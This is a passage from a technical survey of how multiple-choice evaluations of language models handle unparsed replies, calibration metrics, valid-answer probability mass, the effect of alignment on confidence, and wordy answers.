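| Patterns | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| xFinder, an extraction model | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Another human reader | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Pattern matching did almost as well as the extraction model, xFinder, with a fixed format, but both fell well short of a human reader with written reasoning. The choice of method could change a study's conclusion. Step-by-step reasoning was no better than the fixed format when pattern matching extracted the answers (57.6% against 57.7%), but 2.3 points better when xFinder did.

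xFinder's most common error was to report an answer where people saw none. In one reply, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies with this kind of contradiction, and the larger version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid. It flagged 10.9% of another 1,000 replies that argued for several options at once.

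The extraction model sometimes answered the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave it replies written to favour no option, so "no valid answer" was always the correct output. In one test on school science questions, the larger xFinder assigned an option to 67.6% of these replies, and 82.3% of those options correctly answered the question. An error like this credits the tested model with knowledge that the reply doesn't contain and removes a case of apparent indecision from the data.

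Giving the extractor separate labels for different kinds of non-answer may help. The classifier in *Look at the Text* had labels for "no correct answer", refusal and "I do not know", and its best version matched human labels on 99.7% of test replies. It had to be trained, but a small amount of training may be enough. In *My Answer is C*, a Mistral model trained on 80 hand-labelled replies read 96% of survey replies correctly, compared with 35% for an untrained Mistral model and 55% for simple text matching.

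Human readers are too slow to check every reply in a full test, but they can check a sample. The sample should include parsed replies as well as unparsed ones, because a false match looks like any other answer in the log.

### Four ways to score an unparsed reply

Suppose a model replies to 1,000 questions. The parser extracts answers from 830 replies, of which 664 are right, and finds no answer in the other 170. These numbers are invented, though the 17% loss matches the average in the study by Tao and colleagues. The evaluator can drop the 170, count them as wrong, retry them, or report the range of possible results. Suppose that on a retry, 120 of the 170 parse and 60 of those are right.

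| Treatment | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 664 of 830 | 80.0% |
| Count as wrong | 664 of 1,000 | 66.4% |
| Retry once, then drop the rest | 724 of 950 | 76.2% |
| Bound | 664 to 834 of 1,000 | 66.4% to 83.4% |

If half of the 170 replies in fact contained the right answer, the model's accuracy was 74.9%. More generally, let $m$ be the share of unparsed replies, $a$ the accuracy of the parsed ones and $u$ the accuracy of the unparsed ones. Then the overall accuracy is

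$$A = (1-m)\,a + m\,u$$

Dropping the unparsed replies overstates accuracy by $m(a-u)$, where $m$ is the share of replies that do not parse, $a$ is the accuracy of the parsed replies, and $u$ is the accuracy of the unparsed ones. With $m = 0.17$, $a = 0.80$ and $u = 0.50$, the error is 5.1 points. The error disappears only if the unparsed replies are right as often as the others.

Dropping unparsed replies is safe when they fail to parse for reasons unrelated to their correctness. Statisticians call data missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, as when people with high incomes are more likely to skip a survey question about income. Unparsed replies are missing not at random if wrong answers are more likely to go unparsed than right ones. This would happen if models broke the format more often when uncertain. Researchers can't check this from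 the log, because it doesn't record whether the unparsed replies were right or wrong.

The results of Molfese and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often the replies that failed to parse were right. With step-by-step reasoning, the patterns missed 8.2% of replies, and about 63% of the replies they did read were right. Switching to xFinder raised overall accuracy by 2.7 points, which implies that only about a third of the missed replies were right, if xFinder changed nothing else. Some of the missed replies may also have been cut off before any answer, so the estimate is only weak evidence about the models' uncertainty. It does suggest that dropping these replies would have overstated the models' accuracy.

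To defend their smaller samples, Tao and colleagues drew random subsets of GPT-4.1 mini's replies to the whole of MMLU-Pro and found that the calibration results barely changed as long as at least half the questions remained. This shows that the study had enough data, but losing replies could still have skewed the results, because a parser may lose more of the hard questions, whereas a random subset keeps the same mix of easy and hard ones.

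Dropping unparsed replies also means that each model is scored on a different set of questions. Tao and colleagues report 91.5% accuracy for Phi-4-reasoning and 84.6% for DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. This may be because Phi-4-reasoning ran out of space on the hardest questions and those replies were dropped, but the published accuracy alone can't confirm this.

**Counting unparseable replies as wrong** makes sense when a user needs an answer in the required form, since a reply that the software can't read is then a failure whether or not the model could have answered correctly. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reported accuracy with and without counting such replies as wrong. They asked four models to predict how people with given characteristics would answer two surveys, and one of their prompts required a probability for every option in JSON. Claude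 Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B always gave valid output, but the other two often didn't.

| Model and survey | Invalid replies | Accuracy if dropped | Accuracy if counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, US attitudes | 57% | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, world values | 85% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, world values | 40% | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Only the lower of the two figures that Chen and colleagues call bounds is actually a bound. If every invalid reply on US attitudes had contained a correct prediction, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy would have been 0.79, which is above the higher figure of 0.51. Nobody would expect that, but it shows how little we can infer about the invalid replies from the 43% that were valid.

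**Retrying** a prompt after a parsing failure keeps hard questions in the data. It works only if the model's tokens are sampled, because greedy decoding would normally produce the same reply again. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested how models change a stated probability when they get new information, and fixed the rules for missing data before the main run. When a reply did not parse, the software sent the same prompt once more. If the second reply also failed to parse, the software recorded it as missing.

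In the invented example, one retry narrows the possible range from 17 points to 5, since only 50 replies remain unknown. But an evaluator who keeps only the successful second reply loses the evidence that the first one broke the format. After enough retries, a model that splits its probability between a letter and "it depends" will produce a letter and look as compliant as a model that consistently gives one on the first try.

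**Bounding** requires no assumption about the unparsed replies but gives a less definite result. Jhang replaced each missing probability with 0 or 100, whichever weakened the conclusion more, and used the strongest wording for a result only if it still held after this replacement.

The range of possible results is as wide as the share of unparsed replies, so it matters more when the effect under study is small. In the yes/no study, Temkit could not parse 5,965 of 84,088 replies, or 7.09%. A loss of that size would usually matter little when reporting that a model has 80% accuracy, but the effect of earlier answers on later ones was only about five percentage points, or 0.17 standard deviations. Filling in the unparsed replies in the least and most favourable ways gave effects of 0.025 and 0.32 standard deviations, so the direction stayed the same but the size could be almost zero or nearly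 double the reported figure.

The share of replies that could not be parsed also varied by condition. It was 9.71% when a question came with no earlier conversation, and between 6.29% and 7.38% when the question followed other questions and answers, perhaps because the earlier turns showed the model what a short answer looks like. Because the study compared these conditions, losing more replies from some than from others could create or hide an effect.

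Differences between models were much larger. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 4 unparsed replies out of 8,190, while the rate was 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28.4% for Qwen3 30B. Opus and Qwen often gave long conditional replies, such as ones beginning "This depends on". High rates are therefore not limited to weak models. Leaving Opus out did not change the overall effect, but that does not rule out an influence from the other models' unparsed replies.

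Reading some of the unparsed replies can narrow the range with little effort. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example reads a random 50 of the 170 unparsed replies and finds the right answer in 25. The estimate for the whole test is then 74.9%, with a margin of error of about two points. Before, the range was 17 points wide.

### Effects on calibration

The scoring rule also affects how well a model's confidence appears to match its accuracy. Suppose the model's confidence in the same example is 0.80 on all 830 parsed replies. The first three rows below show what an evaluator would report under different rules. The last two show the true values in two cases where half the unparsed replies were right.

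| Treatment or true state of the 170 unparsed replies | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 80.0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Counted as wrong, confidence set to 0 | 66.4% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Counted as wrong, confidence set to 1 | 66.4% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Half right, model's confidence 0.80 | 74.9% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Half right, model's confidence 0.50 | 74.9% | 0 | 0.61 |

Dropping the replies makes the model look perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the remaining answers are right. If the model was just as confident on the dropped questions, as in the fourth row, this hides its overconfidence. If it was less confident on them, as in the fifth row, this hides the fact that its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

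Setting the missing confidence to zero raises the AUROC to 0.75, even though the model gave the same confidence on every reply that parsed. The apparent skill comes entirely from the evaluator's rule, which counts unparsed replies as wrong and also assigns them zero confidence. Setting the missing confidence to 1, as Cook and Song did for unreadable confidence, produces the opposite error.

Something close to the zero rule affected one measure in the study by Tao and colleagues. A second model scored each reply's confidence from its wording and was told to give 0 if the reply avoided the question. It also tended to give low scores to replies that followed the instructions badly, and many of those were wrong. On this measure Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.76, better than the 0.71 of Qwen3-32B, which is more than fifty times its size. The small model's own stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53.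 Tao and colleagues concluded that its 0.76 did not come from better estimates of its own uncertainty.

A format deviation may still be a useful sign of doubt, but an evaluator should test it as a separate signal. An evaluator who mixes it into a confidence score can't distinguish it from the confidence the model expressed.

### What to disclose

A reader needs enough information to redo the scoring under a different rule. For the invented example, a short statement would do most of the work:

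Of 1,000 replies, 170 (17%) did not parse at the first attempt. One retry with the same prompt recovered 120, of which 60 were right. Accuracy was 72.4% with the remaining 50 counted as wrong, and would be 77.4% if all 50 were right. Of the 50, 22 reached the length limit, 15 were refusals, 9 named two options and 4 had other faults.

A study that compares models or prompts should report these numbers separately for each one, since an average of 7% can hide one model at 0.05% and another at 28%. It should also state how it handled missing confidence values and whether the confidence and accuracy figures cover the same replies.

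The parser needs as much documentation as the prompt. That means publishing the patterns in the order the software tries them, the share of answers each one produced, and the result of a human check. Small details can matter. For one model, Jhang's parser could read seven of the 1,400 replies only after it replaced unusual space characters with ordinary ones.

Evaluators often have to repair a parser after seeing it fail, and they may make changes that favour the result they hope for. Jhang revised the parser on a separate set of trial questions, looking at the types of failure but not at the probabilities in the replies, and also reported the parsing rate under the old rules. Temkit reported the results from both parsers and released all the raw replies.

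The raw replies are the most valuable part, including first attempts that a retry later replaced.

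## Measuring doubt about the answer apart from doubt about the format

If a model gives "C" a probability of 0.45 as its next token, it may be uncertain whether C or another option is correct. Or it may give C almost all the probability among the options but be about as likely to start its reply with a sentence as with a letter. Only the first case is doubt about the answer. He et al. showed how to separate the two, and used the method to investigate why chat models are overconfident.

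### Splitting a probability in two

Suppose an evaluator samples 20 replies to one question, 16 follow the template, and 12 of those 16 give C. The share of all replies that follow the template and give C is 12/20, or 0.60, which equals 16/20 times 12/16, or 0.80 × 0.75. The 0.80 estimates how likely the model is to follow the template, and the 0.75 estimates how likely it is to choose C when it does.

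For the general case, let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a reply and $F$ the format of that reply. The probability of the reply is a sum over all possible formats $F'$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{F'} p(y \mid x, F')\, p(F' \mid x)$$

He and colleagues assume that each reply has exactly one format. The reply "(C)" then has zero probability under every format except its own, so only one term of the sum remains:

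$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

The first factor carries the answer uncertainty and the second the format uncertainty. The second factor is the total probability of all replies in that format, a set written here as $\mathcal{Y}_F$:

$$p(F \mid x) = \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}_F} p(y' \mid x)$$

The assumption is easy to meet for complete replies, because an evaluator can define the formats so that they don't overlap. It can fail when the evaluator sees only the first token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C". The first token looks like a choice of option A, but the sentence chooses C.

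### Using a bracket to measure the format

He and colleagues tested two ways of writing the answer, "A" and "(A)". In the second, a direct answer starts with an opening bracket, which they call a format identifier. Other kinds of reply almost never start with one, so the probability of the bracket estimates the probability that the model will answer directly. The evaluator then adds the bracket to the prompt and uses the letter probabilities at the next position to estimate uncertainty about the answer.

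With bare letters, one token carries both kinds of uncertainty. The evaluator can still separate them by adding up the probabilities of the allowed letters. This total is the valid-answer mass, $M$. Dividing each letter's probability by $M$, which is called renormalising, gives the model's probabilities for the answers if it does reply with a letter:

$$M = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid x), \qquad q(\ell) = \frac{p(\ell \mid x)}{M}$$

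### Two questions with the same raw probability

In this invented pair of questions, the top letter has the same probability both times.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top letter | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Second letter | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Third letter | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Fourth letter | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| "The" | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| All other tokens | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Valid-answer mass | 0.50 | 0.98 |
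| Answer confidence (top letter ÷ mass) | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Entropy over the letters, renormalised | 0.61 bits | 1.56 bits |

An evaluator who reads only the raw confidence of 0.45 would treat these questions as equally doubtful. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of each kind, and the model's top letter is right on 90% of the first kind and 46% of the second. The model's renormalised confidence is then perfectly calibrated. But the evaluator would see 68% accuracy and a confidence of 0.45 on every question, and would report that the model is underconfident, with an ECE of 0.23. The raw confidence would also have an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.75 for the renormalised confidence.

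Renormalised confidence alone does not show whether the model follows the format. In this example, under greedy decoding, the model opens its reply to question 1 with "The", which breaks the format, and answers question 2 with a letter, even though it is more confident of the answer to question 1.

The choice of measure makes a large difference with real models. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed ECE from both raw and renormalised probabilities for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, using five small open models. The two results differed by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 after correcting an inconsistency in how their software identified the model's answer. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B on film-review sentiment, where the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with renormalised ones, presumably because nearly all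 the probability was on tokens other than the labels. Papers call both versions ECE, so a published value can be hard to interpret.

### Calibration before and after alignment

He et al. compared pre-trained models, which had learned only to predict text, with aligned models, which had further training to act as assistants. The pre-trained models came from the Llama and Llama 2 families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The aligned models were Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna, which is built on Llama. The seven tasks covered common sense, elementary science, popular misconceptions, logic, the MMLU exam, toxic comments and film reviews. Each model answered with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with five (five-shot).

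The researchers measured confidence as the top letter's probability among all possible tokens, so with bare letters the measure mixed the two uncertainties. The pre-trained models looked underconfident in the zero-shot tests because they rarely began a reply with a letter, which left even the top letter with a low probability. With five examples in the prompt, the valid-answer mass rose and the ECE fell sharply. When the prompt already included the bracket, the difference between zero-shot and five-shot was much smaller. The examples therefore seem to have corrected the measurement mostly by showing the models how to reply, and the underconfidence was largely the error illustrated by question 1.

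The aligned models were overconfident with or without examples. Low valid-answer mass can't explain this, because the models usually began with a letter and low mass makes a model look less confident. Calibration error varied widely by subject. For Llama-2-Chat 70B, the ECE on MMLU was 5.1% in high school government and politics but 37.3% in moral scenarios.

These tests used plain-text prompts, but people normally use aligned models in a conversation format. When He and colleagues switched to that format, large aligned models were underconfident with bare letters and overconfident with brackets. Adding examples improved calibration in both cases, but only to about the plain-text level. An aligned model's preference for opening with a letter can thus depend on how the evaluator formats the prompt.

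Cappelletti and colleagues found the same dependence in newer models. They used a conversation format and checked how often the most probable first token was a valid letter. They then started the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", a technique called prefilling. The table shows the results on MMLU, with calibration error measured by a variant of ECE that adapts the bins to the data.

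| Model | Letter first, no prefill | Letter first, prefill | Calibration error, no prefill | Calibration error, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 0.187 | 0.167 |

Like the bracket, the prefilled words settle much of the format before the evaluator reads the answer. Without them, Llama-3.1-8B would have opened with something other than a letter on about nine questions in ten. It is implausible that the model was unsure of nearly all of those answers, since adding a few words made it open with a letter almost every time.

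Later research broadly supports the finding that alignment harms calibration. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) reports that the result depends on the measure, but that under the strictest one, calibration error rose for every model on every task. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which an aligned model favours certain responses too strongly, including on multiple-choice questions. Further training reduced the expected calibration error from 14–20% to 2–7%, so the damage is reversible. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) still found calibration significantly worse on many measures after instruction training in the models tested.

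This overconfidence can also make a link between doubt and format failures harder to detect. If alignment has pushed the model's confidence in most of its answers close to 1, even accurately renormalised probabilities will show little doubt on many questions that the model gets wrong.

### Training the format and the answer separately

To find the source of the overconfidence, He and colleagues first followed two models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies, and then through training on preferences between pairs of replies. Confidence on MMLU rose at both stages in the Llama-based model, but in the Mistral-based model it stayed level during supervised fine-tuning and jumped during preference training. The probability of the bracket also changed at each stage, so ordinary alignment was altering uncertainty about both the answer and the format.

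The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama on format and choice of answer, first separately and then together. They used an easy artificial task in which the model picks the option that matches a word named in the question. One version of the training affected only the format. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned only from the bracket token, and in preference training, it learned to prefer "(A)" to "It's (A)", which gives the same answer in a different format. A second version affected only the choice of letter, and a third affected both. The researchers then tested calibration on MMLU, which is unrelated to the training task.

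| What the training targeted | Accuracy on the training task, supervised | Accuracy on the training task, preferences | Calibration on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 63.5% | 95.8% | Close to the original model with examples |
| Choice only | 100% | 100% | Overconfident, most of all after preference training |
| Both | 100% | 99.95% | Overconfident |

Before training, the model scored 70.3% on the simple artificial task. Training it to choose the right letter on this task alone made it overconfident on unrelated exam questions. Training it on the format made it more likely to use the bracket but barely changed its calibration. He and colleagues concluded that the overconfidence came mainly from changes in answer uncertainty.

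The experiment used one small model and one artificial task, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. But it shows that developers can change how often a model follows a format without much effect on its confidence in its answers. A difference in how often two models break format may therefore reflect their training more than their confidence in their answers.

### The right answer in other words

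Probability outside the listed options can also belong to other wordings of the same answers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and illustrated it with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed. An option such as "puddle" could then score higher than "whirlpool bath", even though the model puts more probability on a bath than on a puddle. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when the other option is written as "U.S. of A."

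One remedy is to divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is", so that rare wording doesn't count against an option. On a set of elementary science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, used valid-answer mass to limit how much harm this competition can do. Other wordings can't take more probability than lies outside the options, which is $1 - M$. They therefore can't change which option wins if

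$$1 - M < p(\text{top option}) - p(\text{second option})$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" and its synonyms would be only 0.45.

The same test applies to the invented pair of questions, because "The answer is B" is another way to choose B. In question 2, the top two letters are 0.05 apart and only 0.02 of the probability lies outside the letters, so the second letter could not overtake the first, even though the model is unsure between them. In question 1, the gap is 0.42 and 0.50 lies outside the letters. If nearly all the replies beginning with "The" went on to choose the second letter, that letter would win overall. The answer confidence of 0.90 therefore holds only for replies that start with a letter. The answers in the model's sentences could differ, as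 Wang and colleagues found when they compared first tokens with full text.

More valid-answer mass doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models from the GPT-3 era with three prompt styles and up to eight solved examples. Listing the options with letters and including one example raised the mass to nearly 100% for every model. They also ranked the prompts by mass and by accuracy on MMLU. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, the two strongest models. It was −0.84 for both OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, which had no instruction training, so prompts that gave these models more mass tended to give lower accuracy. The correction by Holtzman and colleagues also generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models, so it is of little use for models with instruction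 training.

In their MMLU experiments, adding the question to the prompt raised average accuracy by about 12 points but raised the probability mass on valid answers by only 3, while adding the list of options raised that mass from 0% to 67%. The mass therefore depended much more on the layout of the prompt than on the question. But these are averages, and they could hide a fall in mass on the hardest questions.

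### Measuring valid-answer mass in practice

Valid-answer mass takes almost no effort to record, but studies often discard it. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), the software converts the scores for A to D into probabilities that add up to 1 and ignores every other token. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) also renormalises over the letters. It keeps four measures of each response, including the entropy and the gap between the top two options, but not the mass.

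When a model gives almost no probability to the allowed replies, the evaluator may be measuring the wrong thing. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The allowed replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B showed no visible doubt about what to write, but it was answering the quoted question first. It gave almost all its probability to "A", the answer to that question, and about five trillionths to the five numbers combined.

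Such tiny probabilities don't by themselves show whether the renormalised score is useful. For three Qwen3 models, the renormalised forecasts had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. When Guo and colleagues prefilled the start of a sentence that led into the number, the AUROC rose to 0.62. They also tested the common method of asking a model whether its own answer is true and reading the probability of the word "True". "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability, yet renormalising over the two words gave an AUROC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on trivia questions.

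Token boundaries can also distort the probability mass. In the forecasting test, the prompt for Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B lacked a final space, so the most probable next token was often a space or a line break. An evaluator who counts only bare letters or numbers would record a format deviation when the model was only adding a space. Cappelletti and colleagues avoided this by accepting up to two spaces or line breaks before a letter.

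Some providers return only the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough to bound the total probability of the valid letters. Suppose these tokens total 0.97 and include A at 0.50 and C at 0.10, but not B or D. The valid letters then total between 0.60 and 0.63. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which used models to simulate survey answers, describes a rule for estimating missing options from the leftover probability. However, if no valid letter has a usable probability, the rule assigns every option an equal share. If a model were certain to refuse, the rule would therefore record this format failure as maximum uncertainty about the answer.

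Letter probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The medical study let reasoning models write up to 512 tokens and read the letter probabilities after "Answer:". A high mass on the letters there means that a letter is likely to follow the label, but it doesn't measure how often the model would reach the label. If the reasoning has settled on C, C may also have a probability near 1 even if another attempt would have ended with B. Sampling many full replies, as in the example of 20 replies above, captures both kinds of uncertainty but takes more compute.

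### What the factorisation leaves open

The factorisation is an identity, so it holds however the two uncertainties are related. As answer uncertainty rises, the probability of the format could fall, as the hypothesis predicts, stay the same, or rise. He and colleagues reported averages over whole tasks, which can't show how the two vary together from one question to the next.

To test whether a model is more likely to break format when it is unsure of the answer, an evaluator could keep the model and prompt fixed and measure the probability of the opening bracket on each question. The evaluator would then add the bracket to the prompt and measure the entropy over the answer letters. If the hypothesis is right, the bracket's probability will tend to be lower on questions where the entropy is higher. Questions that involve calculation may be harder and also invite an explanation, so the evaluator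 should check that the pattern holds within each subject and type of question.

Counting deviations with bare letters would be a weaker test. Doubt about the answer can split probability among the valid letters, so that greedy decoding picks an invalid token even when the valid letters' total probability hasn't changed. Measuring the bracket's probability avoids this problem.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, made a similar pair of measurements for a different purpose. Their models had to recall a value stated earlier in a long text. One measure compared the best candidate value with the best token outside the candidates, which shows whether the model will give a value at all. The other compared the correct value with the best wrong one. In one version of the task, 65% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and text length, were wrong values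 in the requested form, so checking for format deviations would have missed them.

The second measure is calculated using the correct answer, so it measures error rather than doubt. The gap between the top two candidates would measure doubt, and with that substitution the two measures could test the weak form of the hypothesis. To test the strong form, the evaluator would also need the AUROC of a low bracket probability as a sign of doubt on individual questions.

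## Studies that link format deviations to uncertainty

No published study seems to have compared a model's format uncertainty with its answer uncertainty question by question. Zhang and colleagues come closest with their work on wordy answers. They call this behaviour verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure. Other researchers have measured whether models break instructions more often on hard problems, and examined what models write when they have no answer.

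### Long replies to questions with short answers

Verbosity compensation occurs when a prompt asks for a concise reply and the model writes one that could be shorter without losing information. The 14 models in the study came from six families and answered 410 to 500 questions from each of five datasets. In four of the datasets, the model had to find the answer in a long text. Qasper uses research papers, LongBench uses sets of documents that the model must combine, NarrativeQA uses whole books and film scripts, and NQ30 places the answer in the middle of 30 documents. The fifth is a version of MMLU in which the model gets the options as hints but writes the answer itself.

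Besides requesting a single phrase, the full prompt included "Please answer in 3 words" and told the model not to repeat the question or explain the answer. The three-token limit for a concise reply seems to have counted punctuation marks as well as words, because "34,432 users" was labeled concise and "Pig, donkey, rabbit" verbose. Some verbose replies therefore had no more than three words and exceeded the token limit only because of commas or quotation marks.

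Zhang and colleagues sorted the verbose replies into five types.

| Type | Question | Reply | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | It is very large | 3029 |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Pistacia has more species | Dracula |
| Enumerating | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Pig, donkey, rabbit | Bunny costumes |
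| Extra detail | Who ran the fastest 40 yard dash in the NFL? | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds | Jakeem Grant |
| Extra formatting | What types of activities occur in …? | "Disappearances folklore" | alleged phenomena |

This list comes only from replies that were at least partly wrong, so it describes wordy errors rather than wordy replies in general. Of the types listed, only vague answers and lists of guesses look like doubt. "Pistacia has more species" is as firm an answer as "Pistacia". The mix of types also varied a lot. Repeated questions made up 68% of the classified replies from Gemini 1.5 Flash on MMLU, while lists of answers made up 48% on Qasper.

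Every model gave some verbose answers on every dataset. The average rate of verbose answers ranged from 14% for Llama 3 70B to about half for the two Mistral models. GPT-4o averaged 29.39% over the five datasets. The 50.40% that the abstract gives for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on NarrativeQA alone. The paper also gives Mistral 7B an average of 74.19%, which must be a mistake because it is higher than the model's rate on any single dataset.

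The researchers scored the replies by recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the reply. This measure favours verbose replies, because longer replies are more likely to include those words, but verbose replies still scored about 12 points lower on average than the others.

| Dataset | Recall, concise replies | Recall, verbose replies | Gap | Models whose verbose replies did better |
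|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | 62.8% | 42.4% | 20.3 | 0 of 14 |
| LongBench | 50.5% | 41.9% | 8.7 | 2 of 14 |
| NarrativeQA | 39.0% | 29.7% | 9.4 | 4 of 14 |
| NQ30 | 54.6% | 45.3% | 9.3 | 1 of 14 |
| MMLU | 65.8% | 53.1% | 12.7 | 0 of 14 |

Some of the seven exceptions were large. Recall was 9.2 points higher in verbose replies from Claude 3 Haiku on LongBench and 9.4 points higher in those from Gemini 1.5 Flash on NarrativeQA. All three Gemini models did better on NarrativeQA when verbose. Other exceptions could be noise, such as Mixtral's on LongBench, which rests on about 20 verbose replies.

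The gap doesn't seem to depend on one prompt. Llama 3 8B also showed it on Qasper and MMLU under two other wordings. The simplest wording, which only asked for a concise answer, produced a wider gap and better answers overall. Recall on Qasper was 63.6%, compared with 56.0% under the full prompt. The gap also appeared when models planned trips between cities under a limit of ten words per step. That result is weaker evidence of uncertainty, because a trip with more cities is harder to plan and also gives the model more steps in which to exceed the limit.

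### Flat distributions over the first token

Because a model can be wrong without being uncertain, Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty directly, but they reported it for only four of the 14 models. For three open models, they used the perplexity of the reply. For a closed model, they sampled several replies to each question, linked similar replies in a graph, and computed a score from the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records these links. The score is higher when the replies fall into more separate groups. Uncertainty rose with reply length in all four models, with a sharp increase at about three tokens.

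The paper reports higher uncertainty for verbose replies on all five datasets, but the plotted scores are averages over the datasets, so readers can't check the result for each one. Perplexity is also a poor choice for this comparison, because the wording of a sentence can vary more than that of a reply such as "16.5".

To explain the link, Zhang and colleagues propose that when a model is unsure, no informative first token stands out, so a safe, uninformative one can become the most likely. If that token is a word like "Average", which can't be a complete answer, the model has to keep writing. The same arithmetic made "The" more likely than any of the four roughly equally likely letters in the earlier example.

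Their evidence for this is six replies by Llama 3 8B to questions from Qasper. The most likely first token had a probability of at least 0.92 in the three concise replies and between 0.39 and 0.59 in the three verbose ones.

| Right answer | Verbose reply | Most likely first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | Average sentence length: 16.5 words | Average 0.48, quotation mark 0.29, 15 0.18, 9 0.03 |
| 97.32% | +7% relative gain | + 0.39, quotation mark 0.21, 7 0.19, 96 0.19, 97 0.03 |
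| 3,200 sentences | "13 times larger" | quotation mark 0.59, 13 0.36, Three 0.02, 3 0.01 |

Much of the flatness in these distributions reflects uncertainty about format. If we renormalise over the openings that are numbers, "15" has 84% of the probability in the first example and "13" has 92% in the third. In the third, most of the uncertainty was about whether to begin with a quotation mark. Only the second example, where "7" and "96" are equally likely, clearly shows uncertainty about the answer.

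The first example suggests that a wordy opening can cause an error. The model opened with "Average" and answered 16.5, whereas a reply that began with "15" could have continued to the right answer, 15.5. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a flat first-token distribution can reflect more than uncertainty about the answer.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) defines a measure that avoids part of this problem. It skips spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. It then renormalises over the 100 most likely tokens at that position and calculates their entropy $H$:

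$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

The result is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. This measure would skip the quotation mark before "13" but not "Average", so it would still mix the two kinds of uncertainty in the first example.

### Length as a rival explanation

The verbosity study's rule detects length, which is only one way to break a format. A hard question might lead a model to write more and make more mistakes, which could produce the gap in recall even if uncertainty had no effect on the form of the reply.

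Zhang and colleagues tried to control for question difficulty by pooling all 14 models' replies to the same questions. A gap of 6 to 16 points between concise and verbose replies remained, depending on the dataset. But pooling doesn't compare a concise and a verbose reply to the same question, so a larger share of the verbose replies could still be answers to hard questions.

*ShorterBetter* (2025) compares right and wrong answers to the same question. Two small reasoning models, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, answered each of 150 maths problems ten times. On problems with both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. Differences in difficulty between problems therefore can't explain the whole link between length and error. But these models were reasoning freely, and a long attempt may be one in which the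 model hasn't found the solution yet. This doesn't show that a model given a three-word limit exceeds it because it is uncertain.

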